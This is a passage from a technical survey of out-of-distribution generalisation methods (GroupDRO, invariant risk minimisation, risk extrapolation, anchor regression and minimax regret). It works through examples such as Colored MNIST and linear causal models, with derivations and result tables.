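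The invariant rule may not be minimax either when the effect of $Y$ on $X_2$ changes only within limits. Suppose $\sigma^2=10$ as before and $X_2 = \gamma Y + N(0,1)$, with $\gamma$ anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The invariant rule's risk is still 10, but the weights $a_1=0.25$ and $a_2=1$ guarantee a risk of at most 4.1. This is Christiansen and colleagues' case of a bounded intervention. If $\gamma$ can fall to zero, $X_2$ may carry no information, as in Koyama and Yamaguchi's studio picture, and the invariant rule is minimax again.

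### What reweighting the domains can't reach

Arjovsky and colleagues' Proposition 2 explains why worst-case training on the two domains behaves so much like pooling. It covers the more general objective $\max_e\,[R_e(f) - r_e]$, in which each domain may have its own fixed baseline $r_e$. Minimising this is the same as finding the smallest number $M$ for which some predictor satisfies

$$R_e(f) - r_e \le M \quad\text{for every training domain } e.$$

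If the risks are differentiable and the constraints meet standard regularity conditions, there are weights $\lambda_e\ge 0$ for which the solution satisfies

$$\nabla_f \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f) = 0.$$

The solution is therefore a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. The baselines affect the weights, but their gradients are zero because they are constants.

In the example, any weighted average of the two domains has an average variance between 10 and 20, which puts $a_2$ between 0.909 and 0.952. No choice of weights brings $a_2$ close to zero, its value under the invariant rule. Measuring regret instead of risk wouldn't help, because that only changes the baselines.

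Arjovsky and colleagues say the proposition shows that robust learning is equivalent to minimising a weighted average, but they prove a weaker result. The two are equivalent in the example because its risks are convex. Without convexity, a stationary point need not be a minimum, and the earlier counterexample with two data points shows that weighted training may never select the minimax model. The proposition also doesn't count against GroupDRO when new domains are mixtures of the old ones.

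*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, November 2026), by one of IRM's inventors, still argues for invariance on the ground that ordinary training rewards only interpolation. In its example, a network trained to add three-digit binary numbers can reach zero loss by memorising a table of sums, without learning how to carry, and then fail on four-digit numbers. Reweighting the three-digit examples cannot add a four-digit one. Risk extrapolation responds to this limit by enlarging the set of mixtures, whereas IRM looks for a different kind of predictor.

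Lopez-Paz draws chiefly on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all admissible transformations. He also cites Bas van Fraassen's observation that to decide which features of a problem are essential is to decide which transformations leave the problem unchanged. In domain generalisation, a person who declares the background irrelevant has thereby chosen a set $E$ in which backgrounds may change freely. Training data from several domains can inform this choice but aren't enough to determine it.

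### One final classifier for every domain

Invariant causal prediction is hard to use on images. With 20 variables there are already about a million subsets to test, and no subset of pixels is the cause of the label "cow". It also fails in the example above, where the errors of the correct rule have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so a test for equal distributions would reject the true cause.

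IRM relaxes the requirement and learns the features. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. The pair is an invariant predictor if $w$ is the best possible classifier on $\Phi$ in every domain. With squared error or the usual classification loss, this means the average label for given feature values is the same in every domain where those values occur, though the noise around that average may vary.

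Invariance isn't enough by itself, since a predictor that ignores the input and always outputs zero can also satisfy the condition. IRM therefore asks for the most accurate invariant predictor:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e\in E_{\text{train}}} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in E_{\text{train}}.$$

IRM minimises the sum of the training risks, not their maximum. The worst case comes up only in the argument that an invariant predictor will also do well across a much larger $E$.

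### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Each constraint contains a minimisation, so solving the problem directly would require refitting the final classifier in every domain after every change to $\Phi$. Arjovsky and colleagues replace this problem with an easier one, IRMv1, in four steps.

The first step replaces the constraints with a penalty. The objective becomes the sum of the risks plus $\lambda$ times a measure of how far $w$ is from optimal in each domain. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on invariance.

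The second step chooses that measure. For a linear $w$ and squared error, the best final classifier in domain $e$ is

$$w_e = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y],$$

and the obvious measure is the squared distance between $w$ and $w_e$. The example shows why this works badly. Let $\Phi = (X_1, cX_2)$ and $w=(1,0)$, so that $c$ controls how much of the effect the representation keeps. At $\sigma^2=10$ the squared distance is about 83 for $c=0.1$ and about 8,300 for $c=0.01$, but it is zero for $c=0$. Training would be pushed away from the right answer as it approached it. The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, because the best classifier makes up for a tiny $c$ with a huge coefficient. Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and gives

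$$\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]\,\big\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $100c^2$, which falls smoothly to zero.

The third step holds $w$ constant and trains only $\Phi$. Otherwise, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any prediction, by multiplying $\Phi$ by a small number and dividing $w$ by the same number.

The last step reduces $w$ to the single number 1, which multiplies the model's output. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this loses nothing for linear predictors with convex risks. A weight vector $v$ is an invariant predictor for some representation exactly when $v^\top\nabla R_e(v)=0$ in every domain, which says that scaling all the predictions slightly up or down can't reduce the risk anywhere. Since the penalty is now just a squared gradient, it can be written for other losses too:

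$$\min_\Phi\;\sum_{e\in E_{\text{train}}}\Big[\,R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\,\Big].$$

In the example, the gradient for the rule $(a_1,a_2)$ is

$$2a_2^2 - 2\sigma^2\big[(a_1+a_2)(1-a_1-a_2) + a_2(1-a_2)\big].$$

This can be zero at both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ only if $a_2=0$ and the bracket is zero, so $a_1$ must be 1 or 0. Setting $a_1=1$ gives the causal rule. Setting $a_1=0$ always predicts zero and has twice the risk, so the risk term rules it out, and two domains are enough here to identify the cause.

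A finite penalty only approximates this solution. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the IRMv1 objective is lowest at about $a_1=0.98$ and $a_2=0.12$. The remaining weight on $X_2$ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of $\lambda$, so reducing it to a tenth requires a $\lambda$ about a thousand times as large. The remaining weight does little harm here, since the risk when $X_2$ reverses is 12.6 instead of 10.

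Larger models behave less predictably. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analysed how reliance on a spurious feature changes as the penalty grows, first in a simplified model and then in small neural networks. They found that the IRM penalty at first weakens the feature gradually without eliminating it, but at high strengths the reliance can rise and fall or drop sharply. In their comparison, GroupDRO reduced reliance on the spurious feature early on, after which the remaining reliance stayed constant. Anyone using IRM therefore has to search for a good $\lambda$. The starting point also matters, because the objective is nonconvex even for linear models.

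*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each training domain its own classifier and predicts with the average of them all, instead of fixing a linear final classifier. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own domain. At a Nash equilibrium, no domain's risk can be lowered by changing its classifier alone. Since a large enough change to one classifier can produce any average, the average at equilibrium must already be optimal for every domain. The equilibria are therefore exactly the invariant predictors, and this holds for many nonlinear classifiers. In Wald's game Nature tries to raise the statistician's risk, whereas here every player tries to lower its own. In the paper's experiments, accuracy was similar to IRMv1's or better and varied much less between runs.

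### How varied the training domains must be

Two random halves of one dataset form two domains in name only, since every relation is equally stable across them. Arjovsky and colleagues' Theorem 9 states how much variety is enough when everything is linear. The label depends on hidden variables $Z_1$ through

$$Y^e = \gamma\cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e,$$

where the noise has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. The learner doesn't observe $Z_1$. It sees $d$ inputs $X^e$ that are a fixed linear scrambling of $Z_1^e$ and other variables $Z_2^e$, and $Z_2^e$ may be related to the noise in any way. It must be possible to recover $Z_1$ from $X$ by a linear map.

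Let $r$ be the rank of $\Phi$, the number of independent directions of the input that the representation keeps. The theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ training domains. They must also lie in what Arjovsky and colleagues call linear general position, meaning that for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$$

span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Under these conditions, a representation gives an invariant predictor across the training domains if and only if it gives one across all domains.

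The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the learned rule differs from the true one by a non-zero vector $x$. Invariance in training then forces $\Phi$ to send every $q_e$ to zero. But a representation of rank $r$ sends only a $(d-r)$-dimensional subspace to zero, and the $q_e$ span more than $d-r$ dimensions.

With 100 inputs, a representation that keeps 50 directions needs 53 domains, and one that keeps a single direction needs 200. Few real datasets have close to that many domains. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, because two domains were often enough in their experiments. They prove that almost every choice of covariance matrices satisfies the condition on the $q_e$ once there are enough domains. However, domains that barely satisfy it could be hard to tell apart with limited data. They had no comparable theorem for nonlinear representations. Later proofs show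 that IRM can fail with nonlinear representations, and also in linear problems with too few domains.

### Coloured digits

The best-known experiment on IRM is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST's handwritten digits so that a misleading feature, colour, would predict the label better in training than the digit's shape does. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels. Someone who reads every digit correctly can therefore predict only 75% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green according to its resulting label, but gave some images the wrong colour. The share of mismatches was 20% in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

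Colour alone correctly predicts 85% of the training labels on average and 10% of the test labels. No mixture of the training domains can reproduce the test domain, because colour and label disagree in at most 20% of examples in any such mixture, but in 90% of test examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
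| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test domain. It came within about 6 points of a network given images without colour, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. IRM didn't become fully invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this was because few images receive extreme predictions, which makes small differences between domains hard to detect at those extremes.

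This is good evidence that the penalty can find an unstable feature in a nonlinear problem, but weak evidence about ordinary datasets, because the experiment satisfies IRM's assumptions by construction. The link between digit and label is identical in all three domains, only one other feature matters, and that feature's link with the label changes between the training domains. Arjovsky and colleagues also note that a domain adaptation method that matches the distribution of features within each label could in principle do equally well on this task.

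They ran a second set of experiments on larger versions of the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each variable had ten dimensions, and some versions added a hidden common cause or scrambled the inputs. With three training domains, IRM estimated the causal weights more accurately in every version than ERM or invariant causal prediction, which tended to reject most of the true causes.

### Shortcuts in text

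In November 2026, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues applied this kind of test to text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They used three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news articles by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They built a spurious correlation into each task in three ways. In the first, the label determined which marker word they inserted. In the second, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted feature. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature and the label agreed more often than they otherwise would. The correlation differed in strength between the two training domains and was reversed in the test domain.

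IRMv1 beat ERM in the test domain in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new data resembling the training data, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. Both methods trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, DistilBERT. This keeps the comparison controlled, but also close to the linear case where IRM's theory is strongest. A complete reversal is also the kind of shift that harms ERM most. Grunenwald and colleagues then studied more natural correlations, such as that between gender and profession in biographies. IRM helped there too, but they had to set the penalty carefully when the unstable feature also carried real meaning.

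Whether IRM works on text seems to depend heavily on the choice of domains. Grunenwald and colleagues describe earlier work on MultiNLI in which IRM helped little when the domains were the dataset's natural genres, and more when researchers built the domains to differ in a known bias. Unlike GroupDRO, IRM doesn't need a label for the spurious feature on each example. But researchers must still divide the data so that the feature's link with the class label varies between domains, which is easiest if they already suspect the feature.

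### When ordinary training is enough

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented conversation between two students, Eric and Irma, who concede a good deal to ERM. They grant that when people assign labels by looking at pictures, and annotators everywhere do so in nearly the same way, the relation between picture and label is stable across domains and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. They contrast this with an X-ray labelled from a biopsy of the same patient, where that relation may well change.

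By that argument, the cow on the beach, IRM's opening example, is a fairly favourable case for ERM. Collecting more pictures of cows on sand may be simpler than searching for an invariant representation. The students do recognise the problem of limited data. A spurious feature such as a large green area is often simpler than the real one, and a network with many parameters and few training examples tends to learn the simpler rule.

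ERM also makes sense when some available predictor has zero error in every domain. That predictor is the best invariant one, and aiming for zero training error is a reasonable way to look for it, although Eric adds that finding it would take data from very many domains. No such predictor exists for Colored MNIST, because a quarter of its labels are flipped at random and no feature of the image predicts the flips reliably across domains.

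A model can also be too simple for invariance to help. Suppose $Y = X^2$, $X$ is normally distributed around zero with a variance that changes between domains, and the model must be linear. $X$ is the true cause, but the only invariant linear rule through the origin is to predict zero. In such cases the students would use cross-validation to lower the penalty and fall back on ERM.

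## Enlarging the set of shifts beyond the training data

GroupDRO protects against mixtures of the training domains, while invariance, according to the causal argument for it, protects against changes of any size to anything except the mechanism that produces the label. Many real shifts fall in between. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) trained models to predict the energy needed to stretch a soft block of material with a stiff handwritten digit inside it. The digit was about 100 times as stiff as its surroundings in one training domain and 90 times in the other, but only 75 or 50 times in the test domains. No mixture of the training domains contains digits this soft, but the training domains do differ from each other in digit stiffness, by a smaller amount.

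This suggests a set $E$ of intermediate size, in which new domains differ from the training domains in directions already seen, but possibly by larger amounts. Risk extrapolation builds such a set by changing the weights on domains, and anchor regression by shifting the variables themselves.

### Weights below zero

GroupDRO's adversary chooses weights that sum to one and are never negative. David Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, let the weights fall to a bound $\lambda\le 0$. With $m$ training domains, their minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) minimises

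$$\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m}\;\sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda.$$

The adversary does best by giving every domain except the worst the smallest weight allowed, $\lambda$. This leaves $1-(m-1)\lambda$ for the worst domain, so the maximum is

$$(1-m\lambda)\,\max_e R_e(f)\;+\;\lambda\sum_e R_e(f).$$

In Colored MNIST, for example, a rule that uses only colour has an error of 0.20 in one training domain and 0.10 in the other, while a rule that uses only the digit's shape has an error of 0.25 in both.

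| $\lambda$ | Weights on the worse and better domain | Objective, colour rule | Objective, shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | **0.20** | 0.25 |
| −1 | 2 and −1 | 0.30 | **0.25** |
| −10 | 11 and −10 | 1.20 | **0.25** |

At $\lambda=0$ the objective is the same as GroupDRO's and favours colour. Any $\lambda$ below −0.5 favours shape. The test domain of Colored MNIST, where colour and label disagree in 90% of examples, is the combination of the training domains with weights 8 and −7, since $8\times0.2-7\times0.1=0.9$. A bound of −7 or lower therefore includes the test domain in the uncertainty set, which may explain why the method suits this benchmark so well.

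An error of 1.20 is impossible, because with weights 11 and −10, colour and label would disagree in 120% of examples and agree in −20%. In the opposite direction, the probabilities turn negative even sooner, once the weight on the worse domain drops below −1. A very low $\lambda$ therefore trains the learner against domains that cannot exist. It can also interfere with optimisation, because subtracting one convex risk from another may leave a function that isn't convex, and GroupDRO's convergence proof requires convexity.

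Negative weights also can't give probability to an input that appears in no training domain. However low $\lambda$ is, the set for Yuan and colleagues' problem contains no digit with a stiffness of 50. A model trained this way may still predict such digits well, but the minimax argument doesn't guarantee this.

### Why equal risks become the target

The closed form can also be written as

$$\max_e R_e(f)\;-\;\lambda\sum_e\Big(\max_{e'}R_{e'}(f)-R_e(f)\Big).$$

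The second term penalises the gap between each domain's risk and the worst domain's risk. As $\lambda$ goes to minus infinity, any difference in risk makes the objective infinite, so only predictors with equal risks in all training domains remain. Because risk is linear in the distribution, such a predictor also has the same risk in every extrapolated combination.

Training can reduce the penalty by making predictions worse in the easier domain, which would never help under GroupDRO. Krueger and colleagues accept this and argue that it can be necessary, as on Colored MNIST.

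Equalising risks across training domains can also protect a model with limited capacity against covariate shift. In a simplified version of one of their examples, a share $p$ of the model's capacity goes to common inputs. Its loss is $4p$ on rare inputs and $2(1-p)$ on common ones. If rare inputs make up 10% of one training domain and 20% of the other, GroupDRO gives $p=1$, with risks of 0.4 and 0.8. Equalising the risks gives $p=1/3$ and a risk of 1.33 in both domains. In a new domain containing only rare inputs, the GroupDRO model has a risk of 4, while the equal-risk model still has a risk of 1.33. The equal-risk model's higher risk in the training domains is worth accepting only if such a new domain is a realistic possibility.

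A causal argument also supports equal risks. Suppose the data follow a linear causal model, the inputs include all causes of the label, and each domain results from an intervention on the inputs. If the learned coefficient on some input is wrong, fixing that input at a value $x$ adds a quadratic function of $x$ to the risk. A quadratic takes the same value at no more than two points, so the risks can't be equal at three values of $x$. Equal risks across three such interventions on every input therefore ensure that the learned coefficients are the causal ones, but few datasets include that many interventions.

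In practice, Krueger and colleagues prefer a variant called V-REx, which penalises the variance of the training risks:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e R_e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big).$$

Setting $\beta=0$ in V-REx gives a sum of the risks, and a large $\beta$ again forces them to be equal. The variance is half the average squared difference between pairs of risks, so its gradient shrinks smoothly as the risks converge. With two domains, MM-REx penalises the absolute difference instead, and its gradient jumps when the worse domain changes. V-REx was more stable in the experiments, but its objective is not a maximum over a stated set of domains.

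### Results on coloured digits

On Colored MNIST, accuracy in the test domain was 68.7% for V-REx, 66.9% for IRM and 66.1% for MM-REx, too close to rank the three methods with confidence. GroupDRO reached only 22.3%, as expected when the test domain lies outside every mixture of the training domains.

Krueger and colleagues then added covariate shift to the training domains by changing the balance of the two classes, the balance of particular digits, or the shades of red and green. With the original settings, V-REx beat IRM in every version. They also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At some severe levels, IRM never did better than guessing, while V-REx beat guessing in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for colours. V-REx can evidently succeed under shifts where IRM fails, but a success rate of 2% is little use to someone who must choose the settings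 without seeing the test domain.

The timing of the penalty also matters, and the best results came from raising it after about 100 passes through the data. Raising it before the network has learned useful features pushes the network towards a constant prediction. Once the network has memorised the training set, all the risks are near zero, so their variance is too, and penalising it has almost no effect. GroupDRO has the same problem with networks that fit their training data perfectly.

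V-REx and ERM performed almost equally on four ordinary benchmarks, averaging 70.6% and 70.7%. The large gains on coloured digits therefore depend on a shift that is unusually clear in the training domains.

### Domains with different amounts of noise

Equal risks are a poor target when some domains are harder for every predictor. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, the label noise has variance $\sigma^2=10$ in one training domain and 20 in the other. The rule $a_1X_1+a_2X_2$ has the same risk in both only if $a_1=0$ and $a_2=1$, so risk extrapolation predicts from the effect alone. The resulting predictor has a risk of 1 in both training domains. If $X_2$ changes sign in a domain with $\sigma^2=10$, its risk is 81, compared with 73.6 for ERM and 10 for the causal rule.

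If only the noise in $X_2$ differed between the domains, equal risks would require $a_2=0$ and the method would find the causal rule. Krueger and colleagues report both outcomes. In one version with unequal label noise, V-REx's squared error in estimating the weights on the effects was 19.15, compared with 0.10 for IRM. They tried subtracting the label's variance from each domain's risk, but this made results worse where the label noise was equal.

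Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, extrapolate IRM's penalty instead of the risk. The usual penalty averages the gradient over a domain and then squares it, so it isn't linear in the distribution, and the penalty for a weighted combination of domains isn't the weighted sum of their penalties. They instead square each example's gradient and then average, which gives a linear upper bound. They report better accuracy than earlier IRM variants. But the new penalty is sensitive to noise. For the causal rule in the example above, it equals 400 in one domain and 1,600 in the other, whereas the original penalty is zero in both.

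### Anchor regression

A set defined by extrapolated weights doesn't specify which physical changes it contains. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) instead defines the set in terms of the changes themselves. An anchor $A$ is a variable, such as location, time or experimental batch, that may influence the other variables but isn't influenced by any of them. It must be measured during training but isn't needed afterwards.

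The method splits the prediction error $Y-b\cdot X$ into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict, written $P_A(Y-b\cdot X)$, and the rest. It then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-b\cdot X)\big)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(P_A(Y-b\cdot X)\big)^2\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ leaves a variable unchanged. When the anchor labels the domains, the second term is the mean squared value of the domains' average errors. A large $\gamma$ therefore penalises a predictor that is systematically too high in one domain and too low in another. Anyone with standard regression software can fit the model, by multiplying the domain averages of $X$ and $Y$ by $\sqrt\gamma$ before running an ordinary regression.

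Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the differences between domains and fits what remains, while $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation that the anchor causes. If the anchor affects $Y$ only through $X$, this limit is the causal coefficient.

The guarantee holds for a linear causal model with hidden variables $H$:

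$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}=\mathbf B\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\\H\end{pmatrix}+\varepsilon+\mathbf M A.$$

The matrix $\mathbf M$ records how strongly the anchor pushes each variable. In a new domain, some fixed or random shift $v$ replaces $\mathbf MA$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the anchor objective equals the largest risk over the fixed shifts in

$$C^\gamma=\big\{v:\;vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,\mathbf M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,\mathbf M^\top\big\}.$$

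The symbol $\preceq$ means that in every direction, the square of the shift is at most $\gamma$ times the mean square of the training shifts. The new shift can be up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the typical size in training, but it must be zero in any direction in which the anchor caused no shift during training.

The proof starts from the prediction error, which in a linear model is $u\cdot(\varepsilon+v)$, where the vector $u$ depends on $b$. The noise $\varepsilon$ contributes the same amount to the risk in every domain, which is the first term of the objective. The shift $v$ contributes $(u\cdot v)^2$, and the second term is the maximum of this over $C^\gamma$.

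### From ordinary regression to the causal coefficient

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the choice of $\gamma$ with an anchor that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a hidden variable $H$ and the equations

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y.$$

$H$ and the noise terms all have variance 1. If a shift $v$ replaces $A$, a prediction $bX$ has risk

$$(1-b)^2(v^2+1)+(3-b)^2+1,$$

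and anchor regression gives $b=(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$.

| $\gamma$ | $b$ | Risk, no shift | Risk, $v=1$ | Risk, $v=\sqrt5$ | Risk, $v=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | **3.00** | 4.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.22 | **3.67** | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | **4.43** | 6.06 |
| ∞ (instrumental variable) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

Ordinary regression is minimax for shifts no larger than those in training. The causal coefficient has the same risk under every shift, but its risk is lower than that of the solution for $\gamma=5$ only when the shift exceeds about 3.5.

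The causal coefficient can also be the wrong choice for large shifts. Suppose that the anchor pushes $H$ instead of $X$, so that $H=A+\varepsilon_H$ and $X=H+\varepsilon_X$. The causal coefficient is still 1, but its risk is now $4v^2+5$, which grows without limit. With a large $\gamma$, anchor regression approaches $b=3$, whose risk stays at 5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also give a simulation where the causal coefficient does worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift. Anchor regression therefore aims for robustness to the kind of change seen in the data, whether or not the resulting coefficient is causal.

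### Worst-case risk in structural equation models

Later work relaxes the linear model and the need for an anchor. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, allow the coefficients linking the variables to be random and the shifts to act on the target as well as the inputs. They assume one unshifted reference domain with risk $R_O$ and several shifted ones. Their set contains every shift at most $\gamma$ times as strong, in mean square, as some weighted combination of the observed shifts. For $\gamma\ge 1$, their formula for the worst-case risk simplifies to

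$$\gamma\,\max_e R_e(\beta)\;-\;(\gamma-1)\,R_O(\beta),$$

where the maximum is over the shifted domains. They prove that, except in a negligible set of cases, exactly one predictor minimises this risk and that one can estimate it consistently. In a companion paper, *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models*, they fix the weights on the observed shifts in advance, which yields an explicit formula for the best predictor.

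This is risk extrapolation again, with a negative weight on the reference domain. In the anchor example, the rule $b=2$ has a risk of 3 without a shift and 4 at $v=1$. Weighting the shifted risk by 5 and the unshifted risk by −4 gives $5\times4-4\times3=8$, which is the rule's true risk at $v=\sqrt5$. The weighted combination of the two distributions still contains negative probabilities, but this doesn't matter here because a linear predictor's risk under squared error depends only on second moments (the averages of squares and products of the variables), and a genuine distribution has the extrapolated second moments. The extrapolation is therefore justified for a shifted linear model, whereas MM-REx lacks this justification for neural networks.

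In November 2026, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, built the uncertainty set from second moments directly. They need two training domains, neither of which has to be an unshifted reference, and no causal model at all. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the matrices of second moments in the two domains. The set contains every distribution whose matrix $M$ satisfies

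$$M\;\preceq\;\tfrac12(M_1+M_2)+\tfrac\gamma2\,M_\Delta^+.$$

$M_\Delta^+$ measures the absolute size of the difference between the domains in each direction, since one domain may vary more in some directions and less in others. The worst-case risk is then exactly the average training risk plus $\gamma/2$ times a penalty. The penalty is zero at the coefficients where the gradient of the difference between the two domains' risks is zero.

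With $\gamma=0$ this gives ordinary regression, and as $\gamma$ grows the solution approaches those coefficients. The coefficients are causal only under extra conditions. In the example with unequal label noise, they are $a_1=0$ and $a_2=1$, the same anticausal rule that equal risks produce. The prediction guarantee still holds, because it does not cover a reversal of the effect.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study test shifts in directions not seen in training. If every training domain uses the same scanner, for instance, many causal models fit the training data equally well but predict different effects from a new one, so the learner can't compute the worst-case risk. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang therefore take the maximum risk over every model that fits the training data, as well as over the possible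 shifts, and show that existing robust methods are suboptimal by this standard. On gene-expression data, the disadvantage of those methods grew as more of the test data came from unseen environments.

Most of this theory concerns linear prediction. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) extends it to inputs that become linearly related after some nonlinear transformation. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) creates artificial domains by reweighting a single training distribution, under assumptions about how noise enters the label.

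### More distributions than the mixtures

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the set for principal component analysis, which summarises many variables by a few directions that keep as much of the variance as possible. The variance kept depends only on the covariance matrix, so the directions with the best worst-case performance across the training domains are also minimax over every zero-mean distribution whose covariance is a weighted average of the training covariances.

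This set is strictly larger than GroupDRO's. Suppose two training domains are normal with different covariances. The guarantee also covers a normal distribution with the average of those covariances, which is generally not a mixture of the two. The guarantee does not cover a domain whose covariance is more extreme than those of the training domains, so the set adds distributions of other shapes but no larger shifts.

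A small example shows the benefit within the set. The variances along three axes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in the first domain and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The single direction chosen on the pooled data is the first axis, which keeps 90% of the variance in the first domain and none in the second. The worst-case choice combines the first and third axes and keeps 36% of the variance in each domain.

Fries and colleagues also tested the approach on ecosystem measurements from 13 regions of the world, training on five and testing on the other eight. With each region scaled to the same total variance, the version that minimises the largest regret did better than pooling in the worst test region in 16 of 20 random splits. The median gain was 7 percentage points of variance explained. Giving every region equal weight also beat pooling, though usually by less. The test regions may lie outside the set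 that the guarantee covers, so these gains are encouraging but do not test the theorem.

### Which distributions each method covers

Training domains can suggest the directions in which future domains will differ, but not how far. The user chooses how large a shift to guard against by setting $\lambda$ or $\gamma$, or by allowing shifts of any size.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Assumption that justifies the set |
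|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | Every mixture of the training domains | Only the proportions of known domains change |
| Worst-case low-rank approximation | Zero-mean distributions whose covariance is an average of the training covariances | The loss depends only on covariance |
| MM-REx | Combinations of training domains with weights of at least $\lambda$, including some with negative probabilities | Larger shifts continue the differences between training domains |
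| Anchor regression | Shifts up to $\sqrt\gamma$ times the training size, in directions the anchor affects | Shifts add to the variables of a linear model |
| Causal regularisation with two domains | Second moments up to the training average plus $\gamma/2$ times the difference | Future second moments stay within the bound |
| Regression on the causes | All interventions on the inputs | The mechanism that produces the label stays fixed |

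## Minimising worst-case regret, or giving up the worst case

GroupDRO and risk extrapolation both compare raw risks across domains, which causes trouble when one domain is much noisier than another. Suppose a model predicts a single number $\theta$ under squared error. In a quiet domain the labels have mean 0 and variance 0.1. In a noisy domain they have mean 0.8 and variance 0.9. The two risks are

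$$R_{\text{quiet}} = \theta^2 + 0.1, \qquad R_{\text{noisy}} = (\theta - 0.8)^2 + 0.9,$$

and the lowest possible values are 0.1 and 0.9. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 0.8, the quiet domain's risk is at most 0.74, so the noisy domain is always the worst. The minimax rule therefore chooses $\theta = 0.8$, just as it would if the quiet domain did not exist.

| Rule | $\theta$ | Risk, quiet | Risk, noisy | Largest regret |
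|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 90% of data from the quiet domain | 0.08 | 0.11 | 1.42 | 0.52 |
| Smallest worst-case risk | 0.80 | 0.74 | **0.90** | 0.64 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.40 | 0.26 | 1.06 | **0.16** |

Compared with the regret rule, the minimax rule lowers the risk in the noisy domain by 15% and nearly triples it in the quiet one.

One response is to keep the maximum but subtract a baseline $r_e$ from each domain's risk first. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, compare two such baselines, the risk of always predicting zero and the lowest achievable risk. The second gives regret. If the allowed predictors include each domain's best one, $f^e$, then under squared error

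$$\text{regret of } f \text{ in } e \;=\; \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f^e(X) - f(X))^2\big].$$

The noise has dropped out, so the regret rule gives the predictor that the minimax rule would choose if the labels had no noise.

Minimax regret covers the same uncertainty set $E$ as GroupDRO but measures performance by regret instead of risk. Freni and colleagues prove that the largest regret over all mixtures of the training domains equals the largest regret in any single domain. A mixture's risk is the weighted average of its domains' risks, and its lowest achievable risk is at least the weighted average of their lowest achievable risks, so its regret can't exceed the largest regret among those domains.

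### The coefficients nearest zero

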